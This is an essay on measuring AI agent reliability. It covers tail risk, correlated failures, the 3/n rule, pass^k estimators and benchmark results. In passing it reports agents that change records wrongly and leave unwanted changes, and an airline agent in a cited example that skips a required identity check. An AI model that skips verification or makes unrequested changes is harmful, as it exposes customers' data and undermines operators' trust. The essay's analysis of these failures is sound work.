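In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use the same formula for a program that processes a long series of inputs.

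If q is 1 in 100,000 and each run contains 5 irreversible actions, a single run has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a loss. Anyone who watched a few hundred runs would probably call the agent safe. But the chance of at least one loss is 63% over 20,000 runs and 95% over 60,000.

The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so extra steps that only read files don't directly change the risk. Adding a sixth irreversible action to each run raises it from 63% to 70%. A longer run can still raise q, because it gives the agent more chances to form a false belief that makes an email or a payment wrong.

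If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, 100,000 irreversible actions correspond to 12.5 million calls. But it is better for an operator to count its own irreversible actions, because Anthropic warns that averages like this one can hide the riskiest deployments.

The expected number of losses is easy to confuse with the chance of a loss. In the example the expected number is exactly 1, yet 37% of such deployments would have no losses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) confuse the two in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For a model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million, they approximate the chance of at least one harmful answer per day as qm = 1. That approximation works only when qm is well below 1, and the correct figure here is again 63%.

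Real actions don't all carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula, in which p_i is the probability that query i produces the bad outcome:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

A few risky actions can cause most of the expected losses. If 100 of the 100,000 actions each had a 1% chance of causing a loss and the others each had a one-in-a-million chance, those 100 would account for about 90% of the total.

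### Two agents with the same average loss

Suppose agent A loses 1 unit of value in 10% of its runs, and agent B loses 1,000 units in 0.01% of its runs. Both lose 0.1 units per run on average, but they differ on almost every other measure.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 10 |
| Value-at-risk at 99% | 1 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | 1 | 10 |
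| Expected shortfall at 99.9% | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of no loss in 1,000 runs | almost 0 | 90% |

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. B's variance is about 1,100 times A's. Variance is a crude measure of danger, though, because it counts unusually good results as well as unusually bad ones.

Banks and investors use two measures that describe only the bad end of the loss distribution. *Agentic Trading* (2026) defines *value-at-risk* as a quantile of that distribution, so the 99% value-at-risk is the loss that 99% of runs don't exceed. B looks safer than A by this measure because all of B's losses lie in the worst 0.01% of runs, beyond the cutoff. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss beyond the cutoff. In the worst 1% of B's runs, one in a hundred loses 1,000 units and the rest lose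 nothing, so B's expected shortfall is 10 units.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general measure for agents that gives more weight to worse outcomes within the tail. Expected shortfall is the special case that weights all tail outcomes equally. The paper estimates the measure by sampling possible outcomes of the agent's next action. A hundred samples would include a 1 in 10,000 disaster only about 1% of the time, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the scoring also detects near misses.

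### What an average leaves out

The simplest formula for risk is probability times severity, which gives 0.1 for both A and B. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* uses it for cases with a single scenario. The formula is often linked to Kaplan and Garrick's classic 1981 article, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. For example, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) credit it to Kaplan and Garrick in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. However, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare catastrophes.

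Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare, large loss with a frequent, small one. They prefer to define risk as probability *and* consequence, and they treat a risk analysis as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario down produces a *risk curve*, which gives the chance of losing at least x for every x. Agent A's curve is at 10% up to a loss of 1 unit, then drops to zero. Agent B's is at 0.01% but stays there up to a loss of 1,000 units. The average loss is the area under the curve, which is the same for both agents, so it doesn't reflect the difference in shape.

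Kaplan and Garrick also add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of and assign it a probability. Risk analyses of agents need this category too, because an analyst in early 2026 would probably not have listed a false tip about a murder among the possible results of an automated web test.

### When the difference matters

Someone who wants to minimize expected loss should be indifferent between A and B if the units capture everything that matters. If losses are independent, the agents' average losses per run also become more alike as the number of runs grows. Over a million runs, both lose about 100,000 units, with a standard deviation of 300 for A and 10,000 for B. A company with large reserves could reasonably treat B's rare losses as an ordinary cost of business.

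However, the units often leave out some of the harm. A company that loses a thousand dollars on each of a thousand days can adjust, while one that loses a million dollars in a day may be unable to pay its staff. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk, partly because a risk-averse person puts more weight on the extremes. But even someone who isn't risk-averse can have reason to prefer A. If B's large loss does 1,500 units of harm once the missed wages are counted, its expected loss is 0.15, and A has the better expected value.

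It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose the company that runs the agent has only 500 units to lose. It can pay for at most half of B's large loss, so its own expected loss from B is 0.05 per run, half its expected loss from A. Customers or the public bear the rest. A company that considered only its own losses would choose B merely because others bear part of the loss.

Finally, nobody knows these probabilities in advance. A developer who tested both agents on 1,000 runs would see about 100 units of losses from A and, nine times out of ten, none from B, so choosing by test results would usually mean choosing B. A would also produce plenty of failures to learn from, and the developer might well fix the cause.

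### When one loss ends everything

Some losses end the activity, for instance by bankrupting the company. Suppose each run earns 1 unit before losses and the company plans 100,000 runs. With either agent, it can expect to earn 90,000 units after losses. If B's 0.01% chance per run of losing 1,000 units were instead a 0.01% chance of closing the company, the company would complete only about 10,000 runs on average and could expect to earn about 10,000 units. Its chance of completing all 100,000 runs would be about 1 in 22,000.

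The deployment is now a series system in which each part is an entire run, so it fails if any one run fails. Even a risk-neutral decision-maker should strongly prefer A in this case, because the loss includes everything the company would have earned afterwards.

Maximizing expected value doesn't always require caution about ruin, though. If a bet doubles the company's money with probability 60% and takes all of it otherwise, each bet raises the expected amount by 20%. After ten bets, the expected amount is 6.2 times the original, but the company has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. A strict expected-value maximizer would still accept every bet, because the tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs near-certain ruin. Most people would refuse long before the tenth bet, because maximizing expected money isn't their goal. Most uses of agents are more like the first example, with a roughly fixed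 gain per run. In those cases, maximizing expected value and ordinary caution lead to the same choices.

### Losses with a shared cause

All these calculations treat losses in different runs as independent. But thousands of runs may use the same model, instructions and tools, so one flaw can affect all of them. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, a content filter crashed many of the Magentic-One runs.

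The next table shows how much this matters. Every row has 20,000 runs, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a loss, so the expected number of losses is always 1.

| How losses arise | Chance of any loss | Average number of losses, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each run | 63% | 1.6 |
| A 1% chance of a bad update that makes 0.5% of runs fail | 1% | 100 |
| All runs fail together or none do | 0.005% | 20,000 |

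Assuming independence overstates the chance that something goes wrong and understates how bad it can get. If losses are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%, and the chance of a hundred is negligible. With the bad update, when there are any losses, there are typically a hundred. Running more copies of a flawed agent also adds losses without averaging anything out, because the copies share the same flaw. *Agentic Trading* notes that value-at-risk and expected shortfall assume known correlations and stable distributions, and it's hard to see how a company could be sure of either for an agent whose model changes every few months.

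Mistakes within a single run can also share a cause. An agent that has the wrong price in its context may send the wrong quote to all 200 customers on a list, so that one misreading leads to 200 irreversible mistakes.

When safeguards can fail from a shared cause, the overall chance of failure rises. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 actions and a separate reviewer misses one harmful action in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful action gets through once in a million. If a tenth of the agent's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, one gets through about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Paté-Cornell stresses that backups need to fail as independently as possible, and that an event such as a flood can hit every component at once. Butler and Finelli found no good justification for assuming that separately written versions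 of a program fail independently. That assumption is much harder to justify for two copies of one language model.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without a single irreversible failure. The true failure rate p could still be above zero, because a clean record has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at the 95% confidence level:

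p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, provided they had more than 30 cases. A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. To show that it is below 1 in 20,000, the loss rate in the earlier example, the tester would need 60,000, three times as many runs as the whole deployment.

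Under the rule, the upper bound after n clean runs is an average of three failures in the next n runs, or thirty in a deployment ten times as large as the test.

An agent also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. If the agent fails once, the tester would need about 47,000 runs in total to establish the same bound.

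The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and treating it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds chosen to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose a tester watches for 20 kinds of loss and sees none in 300 runs. The bound for each kind is 1%, and adding them suggests a total risk of 20%. But the 300 runs contained no loss of any kind, so the bound on the total is also 1%. Similarly, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, guidance tells drug companies to use the 3/n rule for some side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, which can make those effects look more common than they are.

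Testers can check some reliability targets this way. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the protection software for the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean tests would support that. The targets for flight-control software are too strict to check by testing. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The first failure would take over a million years on average to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

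Agents fall in between. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, so 30,000 runs are expensive but possible. A person or a program also has to check each run for damage, including damage that produces no error message.

### Why the runs have to be the right ones

The 3/n rule assumes that test runs are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand runs can easily violate these assumptions if they consist of 100 tasks repeated 300 times each. They would provide a lot of evidence about those tasks but little about others. If an agent causes a loss whenever a customer's backup is missing, and none of the 100 tasks includes a missing backup, more repetitions won't reveal the problem. When n counts different tasks instead of runs, it is only 100, so the test can only rule out that more than about 3% of tasks are dangerous.

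A record of failure-free operation can also lose its value as evidence when the system changes. Littlewood points out that fixing a program can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault could be. The conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last fix. By that standard, a new model version, and perhaps even a rewritten set of instructions, would reset an agent's record of 30,000 runs to zero.

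### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to get around the 3/n rule by learning more from each test. Angell and colleagues first showed how much ordinary tests can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

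To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a hundredth of an occurrence. With about 500 samples, they could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. It would probably be much harder to apply to long agent runs, because the correction multiplies together a ratio for every word the agent writes.

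Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, even if it didn't when tested. They look at how fast the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. From 900 queries they forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

That is impressive, but a tenfold error can be the difference between expecting one disaster and expecting none. The method also fails if the test set lacks a rare kind of dangerous input. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same forecast on real prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. They argue that if a model's behavior on common inputs reveals little about its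 behavior on rare ones, no forecast based on common inputs can succeed.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the pattern of its milder ones. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple grid world with rare traps. Nobody seems to have shown that this training works for agents that send emails or move money.

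## Measuring reliability by repeating the same task

A failure that happens once in 20,000 runs is hard to observe, but many agents fail often enough that testers can measure their reliability directly. A tester gives the agent the same task several times, restoring the starting conditions before each run, and counts the successes. An average success rate can't replace this test because it doesn't show whether an agent that solved a task once would solve it again.

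### Two scores for repeated runs

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k and pass^k both equal p when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0, unless p is 0 or 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Pass^k has the same formula as p^N for a run of N steps, but it counts whole runs instead of steps.

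pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the successful attempt and throw the others away, as with code that has a good set of tests. pass^k is more useful when every run counts, as with an agent that handles refunds. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in business software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because eventual success after repeated retries is not how its intended users would work.

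### Estimating the scores from the same runs

Nobody knows p, so a tester has to estimate both scores from c successes in n runs. One way is to consider every possible group of k runs out of the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. The estimates are the share of groups with no failure and the share with at least one success:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

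Any group of k runs has probability p^k of containing only successes, so the expected fraction of groups with only successes is also p^k. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average if the tester repeated the whole evaluation many times.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. There are 45 ways to choose 8 of these runs, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. A simpler method, called the plug-in estimate, raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

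The two differ because the plug-in method in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count the same success several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that reusing an old run is not the same as observing a new one. They show that the plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high on average for any k above 1, unless p is 0 or 1. The next table illustrates this for an agent with a true success rate of 80%, and therefore a true pass^8 of 16.8%.

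| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | under 2% |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

One lucky success raises the plug-in estimate from 16.8% to 43%, while one unlucky failure lowers it only to 5.8%. Because the upward error is larger, the estimate is too high on average.

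Both estimates are very noisy for a single task, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in this example. Eight successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true success rate, so the true pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.2% to about 80%.

Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the noise but none of the bias, so the unbiased estimate is usually the better choice for a benchmark. However, it gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so an agent that succeeded k − 1 times gets the same score on that task as one that never succeeded.

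### Two agents with the same average

Suppose an erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on each task, while a steady agent always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 80% | 17% | over 99.99% |
| Steady agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

These are the two extremes. Any other agent that averages 80% has a pass^8 between 17% and 80%. Evaluators therefore have to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because they can't calculate it from a benchmark's average.

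The two agents need different kinds of deployment. A company could find out which tasks the steady agent can do, give it those, and send the others to people. This works only if the company can tell which new jobs are similar to the ones it tested. Retrying would not help, because the steady agent will always fail a task it has failed once.

The erratic agent fails each task a fifth of the time, so no task is safe to leave to it unsupervised. But if someone can detect and undo its failures, retrying will soon produce a success.

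### Evidence from tau-bench and computer use

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by looking up and changing a company's records. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was only about 25%. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites this drop as evidence that single-run scores overstate how reliable agents are.

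If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was 25%, so the model must have solved many tasks nearly every time.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues asked why an agent that can do a task once doesn't always do it again. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. They tested randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan as possible causes.

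A language model normally picks each token with some randomness. When the researchers turned this off for three small models, the share of tasks completed in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. For all three models, pass^3 was still lower than the single-run success rate, so randomness in choosing tokens can't be the only reason results vary between runs. Reliability also depends on the environment. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to what the agent saw on the screen, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%.

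Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success raised pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi K2.5. In another test, a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failed attempt, and the agent could retry up to five times. Kimi's pass^3 reached 63.4%, compared with 49.6% when the agent learned only that it had failed.

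Both methods used information from the benchmark's grading that a real user wouldn't have, but their results suggest that some of the apparent unreliability came from the tasks. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that picks a different reading each time looks unreliable even if it carries out both perfectly.

To test the third cause, changing plans, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents a plan based on their earlier runs of the same task, then refined it. After two rounds, pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but had dropped slightly for Claude. They see this as evidence that changing plans cause unreliability. That is plausible, but the plans also contained lessons from earlier failures, so GPT-5 may have improved because it knew more about the task, not because it behaved more steadily.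 The researchers also had the three smaller models follow a fixed plan written without such lessons, with randomness still turned off. pass^3 recovered to 21.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, about where it had started, but barely changed for OpenCUA and fell back to 16.9% for UI-TARS-1.5.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined where runs of the same task diverge. Agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (average consistency score 0.87) but varied more in details such as search queries, date formats and the wording of messages (0.69). Many of these differences are harmless, but the details of an email or a payment often determine whether the action is right or wrong.

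### Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox, published in August 2026, is the most extensive test of repeated success so far. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. In each run, the agent talks to a simulated user, follows company rules and changes records with its tools. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and the run fails if a required change is missing or the agent made an extra one.

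The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns come from the published counts of tasks that each model solved in all 20 runs or in none.

| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 71% |
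| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 25% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 82% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are real examples of the steady and erratic agents. Their averages differ by only one percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt for more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once, but on four-fifths of the tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

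Some of these figures are lower than the published ones. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although it solved only 68 of the 507 tasks (13.4%) in all 20 runs. They used the plug-in estimate, which raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, because it separates weak models better. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore contributes 0.95^20, or 36%, instead of zero. For Claude Opus 5, the published 47.5% matches the actual count. The plug-in estimate would probably have been higher, so the published comparison may slightly understate Claude Opus 5's lead.

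A high k also magnifies the effect of any fault in the test. If a perfect agent failed 1% of its runs because of a broken connection or a confused simulated user, its pass^20 would be 82%. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. They also had two AI models check 19,390 of the simulated users' replies for unsupported or contradictory claims. The models flagged 6.3%, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Faults like these could keep an agent from a perfect record on some tasks, but they are unlikely to explain the large gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.

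The failures were also hard to notice. In an analysis of about 80,000 failed runs, 81% ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records, and 43% left at least one unwanted change. An operator who retried every run that looked like a failure would miss most of these failures, and a retry would not remove the unwanted changes.

### Newer models

The newest models in Thinkingbox are much more consistent than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% of the tasks every time, compared with 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The number of tasks GPT-6 Astra solved every time was nearly three times the number for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average was still slightly lower because it also failed more tasks every time, 147 compared with 67 for Sol. It is unclear from the scores whether those tasks were too hard for Astra or whether it consistently interpreted them in a way the grader rejected.

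*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that diagnose faults in software systems. Replacing the model Luna with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it cut the share solved in only some attempts from 32–36% to 7–8%. Three attempts per case reveal less inconsistency than twenty would.

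Agents that are consistent on one kind of task may not be consistent on others. *LEAF*, published in November 2026, tested agents that control robots. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50.0% of cases on the first attempt and in 86.7% within three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 47.5% and 82.5%, and neither difference between the models was statistically significant. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time, so GPT-6 Astra's results look close to random from one attempt to the next. It might instead have learned from its first failure, which would produce similar figures.

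Training can make a model more consistent without teaching it many new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after Li and colleagues had trained it on similar tasks. Its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8% and its pass^k also rose, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs hardly changed. It improved on 291 tasks and got worse on 126, although only 164 of these changes were clearly larger than noise.

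### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton define reliability more broadly than repeated success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, and scored them on twelve metrics grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
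| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results |

Each agent attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files, and the airline part of tau-bench.

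For a task with observed success rate p, the study's score for consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over about two years. Overall reliability rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency stayed modest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents handled genuine technical faults well but were sensitive to harmless changes in wording. They got better at matching their confidence to their overall success rate, but on GAIA not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were right.

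This is at least partly due to how the consistency score is calculated. Suppose one model never solves a task and its successor solves it half the time. The newer model is more useful, but consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Consistency can therefore fall because models are getting better at hard tasks. pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it never falls when the success rate on a task rises.

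Running each task five times also makes erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks. These are so close to the maximum that they can only rise slowly, whatever happens to accuracy. The consistency scores on the same page are 0.61 and 0.84, which leaves more room for improvement.

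Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent is automatically reliable. They accept that this is true of a perfect agent but argue that current agents are far from perfect, and that an agent with a known set of failures is much easier to deploy than one that fails at random. They also acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, would be useless if it gave the same ideas every time.

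In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft that covered 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that reliability would stop being a problem for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but they point out that this doesn't necessarily mean its progress is slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the last.

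An earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents were more accurate on these, and their confidence matched their results better, presumably because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. An agent may fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, which makes it look perfectly consistent.

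The Princeton study's finding that reliability lagged seems sound for the models and tests it included, though the scoring probably exaggerates the lag. The finding should not be extended to the newest models, because the study includes neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5, and in Thinkingbox both are far ahead of earlier models in solving the same task every time.

### What repeated success leaves out

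Like many benchmark scores, pass^k counts every failure the same, however bad it is, so it is a poor measure of the risk of rare, large losses.

Pass^k can also miss harm done on the way to a correct result. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller knew the booking number. The caller was the customer, so the final record is right and the run passes. An agent that did this every time could have a perfect pass^k until someone guessed another passenger's booking number. A check of the final database also won't reveal that the agent sent private details to the wrong person, unless the database records messages.

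The score depends on what the grader accepts. If the answer key contains a wrong refund amount, an agent that always pays that amount gets full marks. If the answer key is right, the same agent gets zero, even though its runs all agree. Comparing runs with each other can reveal errors that vary, but not a mistake the agent makes every time.

pass^k measures how reliably an agent repeats a task under the conditions of the test. Gupta changed the requests in 20 simple office tasks by rephrasing them, adding irrelevant information or including a correction partway through, while keeping the correct result the same. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. The experiment used only two runs per setting and two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. But the experiment shows how an agent can pass the same test repeatedly and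 still fail when a customer words the request differently. Thinkingbox partly accounts for this, because its simulated users phrase their replies differently from run to run.

### How certain the scores are

A benchmark score can estimate either how well an agent does on the benchmark's own tasks or how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Repeating each task more times can make the first estimate as precise as needed, but it improves the second much less.

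Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has M tasks, chosen independently from some larger population, with n runs of each. The variance of the average success rate is then

(V + W / n) / M.

V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the W term, while more tasks shrink both terms. The next table shows the effect on the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. Its figures are illustrative and assume that success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

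| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

Running many different tasks once each is best for estimating an average. But a single run per task gives no information about pass^k beyond k = 1, so measuring both means compromising between the number of tasks and the number of runs per task.

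A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. In a simulated example with 20 tasks run 20 times each, Milletarì and Kundu found an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct method gave 7.3. The incorrect standard error also keeps shrinking as the tester adds runs, so a benchmark with only 20 tasks can appear extremely precise.

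*BC-Bench* calculates its confidence interval from the variation between five complete runs of the benchmark. The interval is reasonable for the benchmark's own tasks, which is how *BC-Bench* describes it, but using it as a guide to other programming work would be a mistake.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks is easier, because hard tasks lower both scores and much of that variation cancels out in the difference. On the travel tasks in Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B scored 53.4% before training and 62.7% after. Each score has a standard error of more than 3 points, but the standard error of the improvement is only 1.1 points because Milletarì and Kundu compared the results task by task.

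Single runs are a poor basis for comparison, especially with a weak model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, three runs of the same agent with the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76%. Repeated runs can also reveal a difference that average scores don't show. In Thinkingbox, the average scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate, with 95% confidence intervals of 63% to 70% and 62% to 69%. But their intervals for pass^20, the chance that 20 runs of the same task all succeed, don't overlap. Claude Opus 5's is 43% to 52% and GPT-5.4's is 27% to 35%, even though the plug-in method favors GPT-5.4.

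If an agent succeeds in all 20 runs of a task, that doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in eight, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero in this case, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain to succeed.

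## Voting over sampled actions

Variation between runs makes an agent unreliable, but it can also help to catch mistakes. If a model proposes the right action more often than any wrong one, the harness can sample several proposals, carry out the most common one and discard the rest. The extra queries usually cost little compared with a wrong payment, and discarded proposals have no external effects.

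### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample from a model is right with probability p. If p is above one half and the samples are independent, a majority vote over several samples is right more often than a single sample, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If p is below one half, extra votes make the result worse.

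| Accuracy of one sample | 5 votes | 9 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 27% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the right answer will win a large enough vote. But if 45% of the model's samples give the same wrong answer, that answer will win instead.

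### Sampling until one answer leads

A vote with a fixed number of samples wastes queries on easy steps. MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the worst case, all the wrong samples give the same answer. The rule then picks the right answer with probability

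1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

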